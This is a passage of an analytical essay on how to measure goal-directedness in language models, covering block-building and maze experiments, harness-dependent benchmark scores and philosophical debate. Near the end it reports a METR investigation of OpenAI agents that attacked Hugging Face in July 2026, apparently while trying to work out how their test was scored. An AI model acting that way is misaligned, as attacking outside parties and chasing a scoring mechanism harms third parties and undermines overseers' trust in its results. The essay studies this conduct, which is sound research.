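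Success at the task isn't a good measure of how hard a system pursues it, because a system may fail for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score compares a model's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

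goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Everitt and colleagues test a model separately on small parts of a task to find out what it can do. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times. Every measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it makes sense to measure each block several times and average the results. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. They record its errors in that test, then simulate 10,000 choices of blocks by a builder that makes errors of the same size.

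Suppose there are five blocks and random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm, the model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task can still get a full score, as long as it measures no worse during the larger task.

Another task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

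Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores, but most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement.

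The score measures something other than ability, since the models best at the separate parts didn't reliably score highest. It also seems to measure something fairly stable, because the models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar in another test, which ranked the models by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues checked whether the decline came from models doing worse in long conversations, and found that it didn't.

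These results still fit more than one goal. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing the tallest tower half-heartedly, or fully pursuing a reasonably tall tower in as few steps as possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. They compare this to how people and animals weigh any task against saving energy.

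### Altered mazes and a useless key

These models are now more than a year old. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls. The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes.

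Arghal and colleagues then altered the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. If the model had been relying on a habit such as going right and then down, rotating the maze should have lowered its performance.

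The next experiment added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

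Psychologists use a similar test to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. They make a reward worthless and see whether the animal keeps working for it. Removing the door makes the key worthless, and the model mostly left the key alone, but in one run in six it behaved as though it had a habit of collecting keys. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most of what it did, and the cruder rule that it tends to move towards keys predicts its mistakes.

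Arghal and colleagues think that behaviour isn't enough to explain such mistakes, so they also looked inside the model. They trained small programs, called probes, to work out the state of the maze from the activity in the model's network. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered some of the model's upcoming moves. After the model reasoned in text about its next move, the activity contained less information about the layout and more about that move. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these internal maps.

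Examining the model's internal map helps with Chisholm's problem of the man who meets his aunt and takes her for somebody else. A move away from the goal square may be sensible for a system with a faulty map, but an observer who knows only the real maze will count it as a failure to pursue the goal. The internal map lets a researcher judge the move by the information the model has. Using the map goes beyond a behavioural definition, though, and gives weaker evidence than altering it and seeing whether the moves change to match.

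### One model, two scores

Testing a language-model agent requires a decision about what the agent consists of. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* presents this as part of a general argument. It divides Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency into four conditions, and argues that somebody has to make a choice before an observer can say whether a system meets any of them:

- **Boundary.** Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick. Someone who uses the stick to feel their way might count it as part of themselves, and someone who is just carrying it wouldn't.
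- **Source of action.** A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to originate its fall. But a formal method for finding the source, such as Kenton and colleagues', depends on which variables a researcher includes.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always gives the same output of 20 degrees has, in a trivial sense, the goal of setting the temperature to 20. Some further principle has to rule such goals out.
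- **Adaptation.** A system that gives different responses to different inputs seems to adapt. Yet it may follow one fixed rule throughout, and in that sense it never changes at all.

Language models raise all four questions. GPT-OSS-20B's network stayed the same throughout the maze experiments, so one could equally say that it followed a fixed rule with a different map as input each time or that it adapted to each maze. It calculated its own moves, but in response to someone else's prompt. The prompt specified the goal square, while the attraction to keys came from somewhere else, presumably training.

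GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the boundary can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, which are software that passes information between a model and a game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

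| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the harness.

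OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning and, in long games, its earliest moves, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its products.

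The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% belong to either one agent or two, depending on whether the agent includes the harness. If the agent is the neural network alone, each harness is part of its environment, and the same agent does better in an environment that gives back its earlier thoughts, as a forgetful person does better with a diary. If the agent includes the harness, there are two agents with the same network and different memories. Legg and Hutter's framework allows either definition, since it scores whatever policy a tester specifies, but neither percentage describes "Astra" unless somebody says what the name includes. ARC Prize handles this sensibly by publishing both figures and explaining what each one measures. The standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

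The boundary also affects how strongly Astra passes Kenton and colleagues' test. The effects of the available actions change from one ARC-AGI-3 game to another, and a player succeeds only by discovering the new effects and acting accordingly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It recorded each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This is much stronger evidence of adapting to the effects of one's actions than a thermostat's behaviour provides. But Astra has to remember what its earlier actions did, and it failed far more often with the standard harness. The same network can therefore appear to adapt well or poorly depending on software that a tester could quickly replace.

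*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but measuring it relative to the road is not an arbitrary choice when enforcing a speed limit. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas nobody has a similar rule for converting a verdict about a network alone into one about the network with a memory. The paper also leaves the exact definition of a frame to later work. Until then, a tester can at least choose the system boundary that fits the test's purpose. A company deciding whether to let Astra manage its files should test the network together with the software it will run with.

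### What goals predict about language models

Philosophers disagree about whether results like these justify ascribing goals or intelligence to language models. Carson Johnston writes in *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* (Western University) that most philosophers, including Block and Searle, think behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. David Chalmers has proposed a research programme that would instead read a system's beliefs and other attitudes from its internal states. Arghal and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard that behavioural measures of goal-directedness face problems when goals are vague, the system is uncertain, or several agents interact. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others proposed in 2025 that we should think of large models as cultural and social technologies, in which case it may make no more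 sense to ask what a model wants than to ask what a library wants.

Johnston defines intelligence more behaviourally, as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively by interacting with an environment. On this definition, a system that does even one thing in this way has some intelligence, and Johnston admits that the definition may be too undemanding to be useful yet. It avoids the word "goal", but "adaptively" still implies a standard of success, so the presupposition objection still applies. Johnston also suggests that the ability to compute anything computable could mark the highest intelligence, but the Game of Life has that ability even when its grid is empty and nothing happens.

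MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the disagreement as ultimately about prediction. Language models are a good test of this view because the full mechanical account that the redundancy objection assumes is almost available for them. Anyone with a copy of GPT-OSS-20B can give it a maze and see what it does, whereas nobody can calculate what a dog will do from its nerve cells. The model's calculations determine the probability of each move. If those calculations count as a mechanical account, attributing a goal to the model adds nothing to the prediction for that maze.

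However, running the model shows what it will do in only one maze at a time. The statement "it will head for the goal square, wherever the square is and whichever way up the maze is" also covers mazes that nobody has tried, and Arghal and colleagues' rotations and reflections are evidence for it. Someone with only a list of the network's roughly 20 billion numbers would have no comparable summary. The summary has limits, because a shortest-route goal wrongly predicts that the model will ignore the key. A researcher could add a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, but that would describe the mistake without explaining it. The description would be more useful if it also predicted how the model behaves with another distracting object, such as a coin.

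Everitt and colleagues' scores for how fully a model used its abilities on one block task help to predict its rank on another, which its ability alone predicts less well. But this supports attributing goals to the models only if "fully pursues the goal it is given" describes the pattern better than a mechanical rule such as "measures less when more steps remain". The models' persistence with the falling tower supports the first description, because rebuilding a tower involves no measuring.

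The same issue arises outside laboratory games. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the conduct of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that conduct by the agents' apparent goal of understanding how their test was scored. This explanation brings together many different actions by many copies of a model, as Bennett's unity condition requires, and no one has offered a single mechanical rule that covers them all. But METR gave it after the event, when an investigator can fit a goal to whatever happened. A rival account, that training on scores strengthened whatever habits had led to high ones, might also predict much the same interest in the scoring.

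The two accounts predict different behaviour in a safely isolated simulation where the agents receive a full explanation of the scoring at the start. They should stop looking if they had been trying to understand the scoring, but many should carry on if they were following a habit that training had strengthened, as GPT-OSS-20B kept collecting keys after the door was gone.
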